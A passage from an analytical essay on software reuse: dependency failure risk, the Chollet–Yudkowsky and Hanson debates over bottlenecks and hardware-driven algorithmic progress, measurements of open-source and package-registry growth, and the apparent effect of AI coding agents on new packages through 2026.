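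A contributor using the name Jia Tan had sent useful changes to xz for more than two years and had gained the trust of its maintainer, an unpaid volunteer who had said publicly that he was struggling to keep up. Freund found the backdoor before it had spread much beyond test versions of Linux. Reusing a library automatically spreads its benefits, but not the work of maintaining it. Millions of machines benefited from xz while one person did most of the upkeep.

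### How the risk grows

Suppose each dependency has a 1% chance of breaking a project in a year. With n dependencies, the chance that none breaks it is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^n. The last column gives the chance of at least one break if each dependency's yearly chance is 0.1% instead.

| Dependencies | At least one breaks, at 1% each | At least one breaks, at 0.1% each |
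|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A project can therefore have ten times as many dependencies at the same risk only if each is one-tenth as likely to fail. This calculation assumes that dependencies fail independently, but many packages rely on the same few others, so a failure in one of those can affect thousands of projects on the same day.

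How much a 63% chance of failure matters depends on how long repairs take. If each failure takes eight hours to fix, a project with 100 dependencies loses about eight hours a year, or about five minutes per dependency. That is trivial for a charting library that saves 50 hours. But for something like left-pad, which a programmer might write in 15 minutes, the expected repairs use up the time saved in about three years. Routine breakage is therefore a much stronger argument against tiny dependencies than against large libraries. The average time lost to rare disasters such as Log4Shell is harder to estimate.

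Developers can reduce routine breakage by pinning, which means recording the exact version of every dependency and installing only that one. A new release then cannot break the project until someone chooses to adopt it. Pinning to an older version of xz also kept the backdoor out. But pinning did not help when left-pad 0.0.3 disappeared, and a project pinned to a vulnerable version of Log4j stayed vulnerable.

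Automated update tools check for new releases, propose the change and run the project's tests, so a developer may need only a few minutes to approve it. They speed up the spread of a repair like the one for Log4j, but they can spread a malicious release just as fast, because its author will have made sure it passes ordinary tests. Pinning only postpones work, since a project that skips several years of updates may face many incompatible changes at once. These methods reduce the work each dependency requires, but somebody still has to write the tests and decide when to update.

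### Bottlenecks in the rest of the system

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a more general argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. The essay is about AI systems that improve AI, but he applied the argument to every self-improving system. In an interview on the AI Podcast, he imagined a device that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration. Air resistance would still limit its speed, and without air, another limit would apply.

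His main example was science. He thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of researchers grew exponentially and computers and the internet helped them. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and larger communities spend more time coordinating. The programming equivalent is a team that uses libraries for nearly all its code and now spends its time deciding what to build.

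In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that people deliberately work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing exponentially instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He also argued that a limit may be too distant to matter, since growth can go a very long way even if it can't continue forever.

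Yudkowsky allowed for bottlenecks. He guessed that making processors a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold, while making researchers think a thousand times as fast might speed it up fiftyfold. By the formula for reuse, these guesses imply that about 80% of the work speeds up with the processors and about 98% with the researchers' thinking. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the work does not speed up when one part gets faster.

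His example of the world economy does not show that feedback alone produces exponential growth, because the number of people and machines was growing too. Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly also requires a stronger assumption than it seems to. When the workforce grows exponentially, the equation for the stock of software gives exponential growth even if φ is negative, as long as extra workers add something. For progress to be linear, obstacles would have to mount faster than a negative φ implies. Chollet based the claim partly on a survey in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries, and such ratings may not measure how much knowledge has accumulated. In the interview, he called his view of self-improving AI an intuition rather than a proof.

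## The case that hardware sets the pace

Hanson also doubts that libraries are the main source of progress in software. He thinks better software mostly has to wait for cheaper computers. His argument starts from a coincidence he noted in a 2013 blog post. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades. Algorithms, the step-by-step methods programs use to solve problems, had improved at a roughly similar rate, even though huge companies develop chips through large, closely coordinated research programmes, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another's ideas.

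Hanson preferred the explanation that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and that cheaper hardware lets them explore more of these ideas. He also considered three others. Digital technologies might improve quickly because people can reason about them formally, but many of them don't improve that quickly. Better software might help the designers of both chips and algorithms, but neither group gives its software tools most of the credit. New algorithms might make each generation of chips possible, but he had not heard chip-makers describe it that way.

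Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence. He agreed that programmers had slowly built up libraries, and that they innovate by improving modules, adding new ones and combining them in new ways. But much code is fragile and works only in one context, so many new modules are old ones adapted to a slightly different use. Programmers try to avoid this by writing more general code, which is hard. Teams also usually sell access to their improvements, which benefits everyone, so Hanson doubted that one project could outrun the rest of the world. Above all, he thought hardware advances drove most software innovation, because good ideas usually had to wait until computers were cheap enough to run them.

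If Hanson is right about near-copies, the number of packages grows faster than S, the stock of useful software. Sharing does not weaken the feedback, since S is already a shared stock. The claim about hardware matters most, because steadily improving machines can keep the stock growing exponentially even when φ is low. In the review, Hanson based these claims on his general impressions and nine years as an AI researcher, not on measurements.

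### How cheaper hardware could improve software

Cheaper computing lets people test more ideas. If testing a new algorithm takes 1,000 hours of computing and a team can afford 10,000 hours a year, it can run ten tests a year, or twenty once the price of computing halves. In Weitzman's model, where growth depends on how many combinations people can afford to try, halving the price has the same effect as doubling the research budget. This holds only where computing is the main cost of a test. When a programmer tries out two libraries together, the programmer's time usually costs far more than the computing.

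Hanson later added that people may already know better algorithms that run badly on small computers. Suppose that for a problem of size n, algorithm A takes n² steps and algorithm B takes 1,000 × n:

| Steps the computer can do in the time available | Largest problem A can solve | Largest problem B can solve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
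| 10 billion | 100,000 | 10 million |

Programmers would use algorithm A until computers could do a million steps in the time available, and then switch to algorithm B. Anyone comparing programs from before and after the switch would record an improvement in algorithms, even though programmers had known both all along.

Language models show a similar growing advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

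Useful ideas can also go unused because developers overlook them. Mixed-integer programs are planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) includes a chart of how commercial software for solving them improved. One version was almost ten times as fast as the one before, after its developers introduced cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers. The chart labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". Hardware may not have caused the delay in using the idea.

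Programmers can also use more computing power to save their own time. A general-purpose library often performs checks and conversions that a particular program doesn't need. If a program relies on three layers of libraries and each doubles its running time, it takes eight times as long to run. If computers double in speed every two years, six years of hardware progress make up for the slowdown.

The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained about wasteful software in his 1995 paper *A Plea for Lean Software*. He recalled that about 25 years earlier, a text editor needed as little as 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995, editors for programmers needed 100 times as much, and he thought modern software would be unusable if hardware had not become a thousand times faster. He quoted a half-joking law he credited to Reiser, that software slows down more rapidly than hardware speeds up.

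Wirth mainly blamed vendors who added every feature customers asked for, and deadlines that left no time to simplify. He did not blame reuse. He and a colleague had spent three years writing Oberon, a complete system built from modules that other modules could extend. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, needed less than 200 kilobytes. Cheap hardware makes it possible to reuse code wastefully, but shared code can also save computing power. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, mention highly optimised shared routines as one way to make solvers faster.

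### Grace's measurements

Hanson took much of his evidence from a study that Katja Grace was preparing for MIRI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected data on how quickly programs had improved and tried to separate out the effect of hardware. The table lists chess and Go separately, although Grace treats them as one domain. In a SAT problem, a program must determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions.

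| Domain | Improvement | Hardware's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% a year in competitions | Mostly excluded, because the test machines were similar |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, with great uncertainty |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear, but the computing used grew 10,000-fold |
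| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | Excluded, because tests apparently used one machine |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in accuracy, except in some vision tasks | No estimate |

Overall, Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, so hardware accounted for half to two-thirds of the total. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies from several fields and judged the two contributions to be about equal.

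Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been unusually fast. One of Hanson's examples was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Grace thought someone had very likely picked this problem to show a large gain. The physics figures came from a report that argued for more spending on simulations.

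It is also difficult to divide the credit between hardware and software. In a Swedish ranking of chess programs, nearly all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump in late 2008. The organisers had moved some programs to much faster computers just as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so the two effects cannot be separated using that ranking alone. Grace found a jump at about the same time in two other rankings, at least one of which had not changed its hardware, so the new program must have contributed.

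### Why similar growth rates do not show a cause

Hanson counted growth rates as similar if they were within a factor of two. That is a loose standard, because growth compounds. While hardware becomes 1,000 times better, algorithms could become anywhere from 32 times better (at half the rate) to a million times better (at twice the rate) and still count as a match. Some cases fall outside this range. For one type of physics simulation, Grace quotes an estimate that between 1970 and 1995 hardware brought a 1,000-fold gain and better methods a further ten-million-fold gain.

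Hardware and algorithms could also improve at the same rate without either affecting the other. Two fields with the same φ and λ settle at the same growth rate if their workforces grow equally fast. Rising demand for computing could cause this by funding more researchers in both fields. Better algorithms could even speed up hardware progress, by making computers more useful and so increasing spending on chips.

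Knowing that hardware and algorithms each contributed about half does not help either. To measure algorithmic progress, a researcher runs an old and a new program on the same machine and counts the whole difference as better algorithms. But the developers of the new program may have needed years of experiments on ever faster computers to find those algorithms. Hardware would then get no credit for the difference, even if progress would have stopped without it. Grace's figures are therefore equally consistent with Hanson's theory being right or wrong. More useful evidence would come from cases where hardware changed and researchers had time to develop new algorithms in response.

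### The hardware lottery

The history of neural networks is one such case. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) calls it a hardware lottery when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s. But training these networks consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which was slow on ordinary processors because they had to keep fetching data from memory. In the 2000s researchers began to use graphics processors (GPUs), chips developed for video games and animation that do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

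Grace's study includes Yann LeCun's first-hand opinion about the same change. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, while other teams had about 25%. LeCun, who had helped develop the team's method decades earlier, wrote in an email that the method was old and that a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs" had made the difference. This strongly supports Hanson's view that known ideas become practical only when hardware improves, although LeCun also mentioned the large data set and eight months of trying out improvements.

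Hooker argues that software tools can also decide which research ideas succeed. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used the languages LISP and Prolog, which suited programs based on logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Good libraries for neural networks began to appear only in the 2000s. Existing libraries therefore speed up some kinds of new work much more than others. An average φ for all software would hide this difference, because φ could be high for familiar methods while unfamiliar ones got little help.

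Hooker's argument is better at explaining which ideas succeed than how fast software improves overall. If neural networks had won earlier, some other approach would have received less attention. She admits that it is hard to tell how a failed idea would have done on different hardware. She also points out that programmers neglected efficiency while hardware kept improving, which left many easy gains. Software could therefore keep getting faster for a while after hardware slowed, which is the opposite of what Hanson's theory suggests.

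Brian Chau made a related argument on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He thought that machine learning's hardware gains came mainly from chips that do many calculations in parallel, and much less from smaller transistors. Specialised libraries were also crucial. NVIDIA introduced CUDA, a tool for programming its GPUs, in 2007 and cuDNN, a library for machine learning, in 2014. Such libraries contain kernels, pieces of low-level code that engineers optimise for one operation.

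Chau expected these gains to run out because engineers can remove the waste in ordinary low-level code only once. He compared such code to a power station that lights a giant torch, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Once the waste is gone, even an excellent engineer can improve a kernel only slightly. Chau also thought that kernels discourage new ideas, because a model that needs an unusual operation runs slowly until someone writes a kernel for it. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs.

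The other limit Chau saw was cost. He cited an estimate that training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would cost about $300 million, and that training one ten times larger would cost about $30 billion. He concluded that AI progress was slowing or about to slow.

That forecast has been wrong so far. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an Anthropic model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Chau's point about kernels may still be correct, since progress can come from other sources when one runs out. His example also shows that the gains from such libraries may not compound, because a kernel, like a charting library, brings a large saving only once.

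### Testing Hanson's theory

Hanson proposed a test in his 2013 post. Processors were no longer getting much faster at serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before, but parallel hardware was still improving quickly. If hardware sets the pace, serial algorithms should now improve more slowly, while parallel ones should improve as fast as before.

Programs for linear programming, a simpler relative of mixed-integer programming without the whole-number requirement, provide some of the best data. Koch and colleagues compared programs from about 2001 with those of 2020 and cite an earlier study of linear programming. To isolate the hardware, they ran the same old code on an old and a new computer, using one processor core. The annual rates below follow from their totals:

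| | 1987–2001 | 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,000 times (64% a year) | 20 times (17% a year) |
| Linear programming algorithms | 1,000 times (64% a year) | 9 times (12% a year) |
| Mixed-integer programming algorithms | No comparable figure | 50 times (23% a year) |

Progress in linear programming algorithms slowed along with progress in hardware, as Hanson predicted. But researchers may also have been running out of good ideas for an old problem, and Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress on it as quite limited. Mixed-integer algorithms improved faster than hardware did, but part of that gain came from the new programs' ability to use up to eight cores in parallel.

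The mixed-integer figure also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Koch and colleagues excluded problems that no old program could solve within 24 hours, where progress was greatest. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that on another set of problems, speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. At that rate, programs would become almost 200,000 times faster in 19 years, instead of 50 times. The trend was surprisingly steady, which counts against Hanson's prediction, although much of the period came before serial hardware slowed.

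An experiment with SAT programs shows more directly how far algorithms depend on hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new programs on computers from 1999 and 2019. All the programs were serial. Each had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, and the table gives the average number solved by three old and three new programs:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
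|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New programs on the old computer solved 41 more problems than the old programs did, and running the old programs on a new computer added 27. Making both changes added 138, so about half of the total gain required both. That share falls to a third if a problem counts as solved when any of the three programs solved it. The program that won a major competition in 2019 solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where a program from 1996 solved 73. The experimenters suspect that the 2019 program's developers had tuned it for modern machines.

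Their results are weaker evidence on whether serial algorithms slowed. On the 2019 computer, the number of problems solved rose from 93 with a 2004 program to 178 with one from 2008, but then only to 195 by 2019. The test had just 200 problems, so little room was left for improvement. On the 1999 computer, which left plenty of room, the number rose from 84 with the 2008 program to 106 with one from 2016, so progress had not stopped.

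Hanson's theory also predicts a shift towards parallel algorithms, and this part of the prediction has done better. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading programs for linear or mixed-integer programming used GPUs in 2020, because GPUs suit dense grids of numbers and these problems consist mostly of zeros. Researchers have since found algorithms that suit GPUs. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) describes one that solved a standard collection of linear programs between 2.1 and 2.6 times as fast as an established method in Gurobi, a leading commercial program. But cheap hardware alone was not enough to cause this shift, because GPUs had been available for years before researchers invented these methods.

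## Whether the stock of shared software has grown exponentially

Kurzweil estimated how fast productivity had grown but gave no figure for the stock of software. Researchers' measurements of the stock range from a doubling every 14 months to a long decline in new code. The results differ largely because some researchers followed individual programs, while others counted public code, packages or the libraries that programmers import.

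### The growth of individual programs

Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, measured 404 million lines of code, about 358 million from 2,118 open-source projects and 46 million from nine closed-source products. For each project, they calculated the constant yearly growth rate that would take it from its size at the start of its recorded history to its size at the end. The median was 21% a year, which doubles a program's length in about 42 months.

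The median growth rate is slower than Moore's law. At that rate, a program of 1,000 lines would grow to about 14 million lines in fifty years, compared with more than 33 billion if it doubled every two years. A quarter of the projects grew by less than 8% a year, and another quarter by more than 47%.

The study does not show that programs grow exponentially, because, like Kurzweil's estimate, it compares only two dates. When Hatton and colleagues plotted all 2,118 histories, they saw programs grow in bursts, pause and shrink. They used a single average rate because no one type of curve fit all the histories. They saw no reason to expect steady exponential growth in a program, since it would require an exponentially growing supply of programmers. They also discarded 72% of the projects they collected. Most of those were empty, but others had a short history or a size that jumped erratically,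 and leaving them out may have raised the median.

The larger problem for the argument about reuse is that the study measures each program separately, while the total stock also grows when people start new projects. Reuse can also lower the measured growth rate, because a program gets shorter when its developers move some of its functions into separate modules.

### All public code

Deshpande and Riehle (2008), in *The Total Growth of Open Source*, used data from Ohloh, a website that tracked open-source projects, to add up the code of 5,122 active and popular projects from 1995 to 2006. The total number of lines doubled every 12.5 months. Programmers often copy code from one project into another, so Deshpande and Riehle also did a count that excluded commits (single recorded changes to a project) that added more than 3,060 lines. In that count, the total doubled every 14.9 months. The number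 of projects doubled every 13.9 months.

These growth rates are probably too high. The sample included only projects that were popular at the end of the period, judged by how many websites linked to them. It left out projects that many people used in 1998 but had abandoned by 2006, so it understates how much software existed in the early years. Some projects in the sample had also lost their early records when they moved to a new system for storing code.

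Deshpande and Riehle also found that the number of commits per week grew exponentially while the average commit stayed about the same size. A growing number of developers would produce this pattern, but Deshpande and Riehle left that link for later research.

If the stock had continued to double every 14 months, it would have grown about 4,000-fold between the end of 2006 and the end of 2020. Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2022), in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, tested this with 172,833 projects from the same website, by then called Open Hub. They found exponential growth until about 2009, a peak in 2013 and then a decline:

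| Monthly measure | Peak | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 184 million (April 2013) | Back to the 2005 level by the end of 2020 |
| Commits | More than 600,000 (March 2013) | Back to the late-2005 level in 2020 |
| Contributors | 107,915 (March 2013) | Back to the 2008 level by 2018 |

The first two rows measure additions rather than the stock, which keeps growing as long as people add more than they delete. But a stock can grow exponentially only if the additions do too, so a real decline in additions would mean that exponential growth had ended.

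Open Hub's incomplete coverage may account for much of the decline. It listed 355,111 projects but had no activity data for more than half of them. The number of new projects also dropped sharply in 2011, which Dorner and colleagues could not explain. They suspected that Open Hub had started to add fewer young projects. If so, its sample was ageing, and activity in it could fall even while open source as a whole was growing.

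Dorner and colleagues' own method may have contributed to this result. To remove errors, they dropped any month in which a project had more than 26 contributors, 708 commits or 553,097 added lines. This excluded 38% of all lines and affected the largest projects, such as Linux and Kubernetes. Because the limits were the same for every year, they would have hidden growth in big projects. They also checked Open Hub's figures for five projects by hand and found no significant errors, but the check could not show whether Open Hub was missing projects.

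Data from a much larger collection support the opposite conclusion. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) analyses Software Heritage, an archive that aims to preserve all public source code, as of February 2018, when it held about 4 billion different files and 943 million commits. The archive stores identical files only once, and the paper dates each file by the earliest commit that contained it. This removes a serious source of error, since an earlier study of 4 million projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had found that almost 70% of the code consisted of exact copies of files.

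From 1999 on, production of original commits doubled about every 30 months, and production of original files doubled about every 22 months. Rousseau and colleagues describe the growth as remarkably regular and report no peak in 2013.

Dorner and colleagues reply that Software Heritage contains much that is not collaborative open-source software, such as example code and personal websites. This is a fair point. They also suggest that duplication may explain the difference, which is less convincing because the growth rates exclude exact copies. Near-copies remain, however, since a file with one changed character counts as original.

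The total amount of public code therefore very probably grew exponentially until at least 2018, though more slowly than the 2008 study suggested. The decline on Open Hub may be a data error, or growth may have shifted from established projects to many small ones. In the second case, the code that other programmers are most likely to reuse grew more slowly than the total.

### Packages and their dependencies

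Packages are closer to what the argument about reuse requires, because their authors usually publish them for others to build on. Decan and colleagues tested whether a straight line or an exponential curve better described the growth of each of their seven ecosystems up to January 2017:

| Ecosystem | Number of packages | Number of dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Exponential | Exponential |
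| CRAN (R) | Exponential | Exponential |
| Packagist (PHP) | Exponential | Linear |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Exponential | Linear |
| NuGet (.NET) | Linear | Exponential |
| Cargo (Rust) | Linear | Linear |
| CPAN (Perl) | Linear | Linear |

Some of these results were close. Each curve was judged by R², which measures how well it fits the data on a scale from 0 to 1. For the number of NuGet packages, R² was 0.92 for the straight line and 0.91 for the exponential. Dorner and colleagues criticise the 2008 study for relying on R², which they consider unsuitable for curves that are not straight lines.

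An exponential curve can also fit the data well even when growth has slowed. Derek Jones analysed daily counts from the registries and found that RubyGems had been gaining fewer new packages per day since late 2014 (*Growth in number of packages for widely used languages*, on his blog Shape of Code). PyPI was still growing roughly exponentially in around 2020.

Neither age nor size explains which ecosystems grew exponentially. CRAN is among the oldest and smallest of the seven, while npm is much younger and by far the largest. Decan and colleagues suspect that outside factors matter, such as how popular a language is and how active its contributors are. If they are right, part of the exponential growth came from a growing number of developers rather than from feedback.

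In every ecosystem, fewer than 30% of packages had other packages depending on them, and a small minority of those accounted for most of the dependencies. In npm, 6% of the packages with dependents, or fewer than 2% of all packages, accounted for more than 80% of dependencies. Outside CPAN, between 26% and 33% of packages had never been updated. Decan and colleagues excluded about 250 npm packages that were apparently created in response to the left-pad incident and existed only to depend on as many others as possible.

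They therefore proposed a measure that takes use into account, the Reusability Index, which is the largest number n for which n packages in an ecosystem each have at least n others that depend on them. An index of 100 means that 100 packages have at least 100 dependents each. The index grew exponentially in npm and NuGet but linearly in the other five ecosystems. In CRAN, Packagist and RubyGems, the number of packages grew exponentially but the number of heavily used ones did not. The difference is small in some cases, but it suggests that package counts overstate the growth of the useful stock.

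Indirect (transitive) dependencies show how far packages build on one another. In Cargo, npm and NuGet, the typical package with dependencies had only two direct ones. Including indirect dependencies, half of these packages had at least 41 in Cargo, 27 in NuGet and 21 in npm. The npm package co had about 2,500 direct dependents and more than 51,000 indirect ones, over half of which were at least five steps away. The ratio of indirect to direct dependencies was rising in these three ecosystems and stable in the other four studied.

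Programmers who build each layer of tools on the last would produce long dependency chains, but the length of a chain does not measure how much work it saves. An author who splits one library into ten tiny packages creates more dependencies without adding function. Decan and colleagues attribute npm's long chains partly to JavaScript's small standard library, which leaves basic functions to packages that other languages would not need.

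### Which libraries programmers import

Mészáros and Wachs studied the libraries that programmers import, using data from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, often with short pieces of code. The data covered more than 50 million posts from 2008 to 2024. They sorted the posts into 12 programming languages using the tags on each question, then searched the code for import statements, the lines that make a library available to a program.

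A library counted as new in the first post that imported it, and a pair counted as new in the first post that imported both. Suppose one post imports A and B, the next imports B and C, and a third imports A and C. The posts introduce two, one and zero new libraries respectively, but each introduces one new pair. To exclude invented names and small personal projects, Mészáros and Wachs ignored libraries that later posts imported fewer than ten times. In a check of the Python posts, 85% of the imported names matched real libraries.

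In all 12 languages, the number of new libraries per post fell as posts accumulated. New words in a long text follow a similar pattern, known as Heaps' law. The number of different words grows in proportion to n^β, where n is the length of the text so far and β is less than 1. If β were 0.5 for libraries, four times as many posts would contain twice as many different libraries. But new pairs of libraries kept appearing at a nearly constant rate per post.

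The method may exaggerate the slowdown in new libraries. After Stack Overflow opened in 2008, even old libraries counted as new the first time someone mentioned them. Libraries that first appeared in 2023 also had little time to be imported ten more times.

Programmers also used a few libraries far more than the rest:

| Language | Libraries | Share that made up half of all imports | Share that made up 90% |
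|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4,366 | 0.4% | 7% |
| JavaScript | 2,205 | 1.0% | 24% |
| C++ | 801 | 5.9% | 60% |
| Rust | 465 | 6.9% | 54% |

For Python, 0.4% is about 17 libraries. A count of all Python packages therefore reveals little about what most programmers were using.

The constant rate of new pairs supports the idea that people keep finding new combinations when new components become rare, but it counts against the idea that a growing number of possible combinations speeds up discovery. The 4,366 Python libraries can form about 9.5 million pairs, and each additional library adds thousands more. If the number of possible pairs determined how many new ones people found, new pairs should have become more common per post. The constant rate better fits Weitzman's model, in which φ is 0 unless better tools let each person try more combinations.

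The evidence is indirect, because a new pair of libraries may be trivial and the number of new pairs per post doesn't measure growth over time. The number of new pairs per year depends on how much people post. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from a peak of 207,000 a month in March 2014 to 986 in September 2026. Programmers still combine libraries, so posts on the site no longer measure how often they do it.

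Newcomers introduced a disproportionate share of the new libraries and new pairs of libraries. Someone with one to ten earlier posts in a language was about four times as likely to mention a new library as someone with 101 to 1,000, and three times as likely to introduce a new pair. If the same holds for programming in general, the rate of new combinations depends partly on new people joining, which is again an outside input rather than feedback.

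### Since coding agents arrived

AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct code over many steps, have made programs and packages much easier to produce. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) of the AI lab Answer.AI looked for a resulting increase in packages on PyPI. They reasoned that if AI had doubled programmers' productivity, twice as much software should be appearing somewhere. In their analysis, published in March 2026, they found no surge in new packages after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The few spikes came from spam and malware.

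Gallagher and Dimmendaal also examined updates to the 15,000 most downloaded packages. Typical packages that first appeared after ChatGPT had 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for those from 2014. But the number had already reached ten by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. The clearest change was in popular packages about AI, which had 21 to 26 releases a year, while other popular packages stayed at about ten. They could not tell whether the developers of AI packages were better at using AI or had more money to pay for work.

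A correction added in April reports that more than 25,000 new packages appeared on PyPI in March 2026, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. According to PyPI (2025), developers created more than 130,000 projects in 2025, or about 11,000 a month. Maria (2026), in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, put the total at over 700,000 in January 2026, so the stock grew by a little over 20% in 2025.

Malo and colleagues analysed a longer series in October 2026. On PyPI, the number of new packages per month grew by an average of 26% a year before ChatGPT. Growth fell to 1% a year between December 2022 and January 2025, then rose to 23% after the first preview of the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry behind Cargo, the rates for the same periods were 39%, 19% and 123%. Growth on PyPI only returned to about its pre-ChatGPT rate, while growth on crates.io reached about three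 times its own.

To reduce the effect of spam, they also excluded packages that appeared to be short-lived. They then estimated how much the growth trend changed after February 2025. A factor of 1.2 in the last column means that if the number of new packages would otherwise have stayed level from one year to the next, it rose by 20%.

| Registry | Packages included | Change in yearly growth factor |
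|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Those with a second release within 90 days | 1.2 |
| Packagist | All, minus removals | 1.7 |
| RubyGems | Those still in the registry | 2.3 |
| crates.io | Those with more than one version | 3.3 |

This is good evidence that the growth of shared code has accelerated, but weaker evidence that agents caused it. When Malo and colleagues moved the dividing date by up to six months either way, growth still accelerated in every registry. For PyPI, however, the best-fitting date was August 2024, six months before the preview and the earliest date they tried. They also mention spam, changes in registry rules and changes in the number of developers as possible causes.

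The number of people writing code probably rose at the same time as their tools improved. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million per quarter in 2023 and 2024, although some of these accounts are inactive. Code uploads to public projects rose by 80% from a year earlier, compared with average growth of 15% a year in the past.

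AI agents' direct contribution to shared software is growing fast. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that AI tools' share of commits in the projects studied rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, not counting older kinds of automated program. Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Such counts can be too low because many developers do not credit the tools they use, but they can also include the same commit twice when a project has been copied.

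More packages do not necessarily make the stock more useful. According to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), 216,019 packages on PyPI, 29.3% of the total, had only one version in March 2026. The third most common word in package names was "mcp", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Many of the new packages are therefore tools for using AI, which fits what Gallagher and Dimmendaal found about updates.

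Downloads have also become a less reliable measure of use. If an agent installs the same library 50 times while working on one program, the registry counts 50 downloads. PyPI (2026) reports that its spending on Amazon's cloud services rose by about 69% between July 2025 and July 2026, after years of keeping costs under control. It attributes part of the increase to agents that install packages for people and to automated builds and tests of projects.

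Lines of code are now an even worse measure of useful software than they used to be. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an attempt to recreate 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop and Excel, as open-source software. Its contributors, working largely with AI agents, produced 2.6 million lines in 12 days. At the median growth rate that Hatton and colleagues measured, a program of 1,000 lines would take about 41 years to reach that size. But the developers rated the typical program in the suite as 50% ready for real work.

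### Why counts cannot measure the feedback

The Open Hub data come closest to a test of feedback because they include the number of contributors. Added lines, commits and contributors rose and fell in a similar pattern, which suggests that the average contributor added roughly the same number of lines per month even as the stock of existing code multiplied. If λ is 1, that would put φ near 0, the value for no feedback. If λ is lower, φ could be higher, because existing code would have to raise productivity enough to offset the duplicated work of a larger workforce.

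But libraries also reduce the amount of code people need to write. If they help a lot, each line does more, and the number of lines per programmer may stay the same or fall. The Open Hub pattern is therefore consistent with both strong feedback and no feedback.

Better data on usefulness would track the packages that working programs rely on, excluding automated downloads and unmaintained packages. An up-to-date Reusability Index would be a start, although it would still give the same weight to a library that saves ten minutes as to one that saves a month. To measure feedback, researchers would also need to know how many hours people worked and how much computing they used, including computing for AI agents, because growth caused by an omitted input can be mistaken for feedback.

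An experiment could separate these effects more directly, much as Fichte and colleagues separated old and new hardware. Comparable programmers would build the same programs on the same machines, some with only the libraries available in 2010 and others with those of 2015, 2020 or 2025. Each time the useful stock doubles, the hours they need should halve if φ is 1, but fall by only about 29% if φ is 0.5.

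## Whether reuse has made software cheaper to produce

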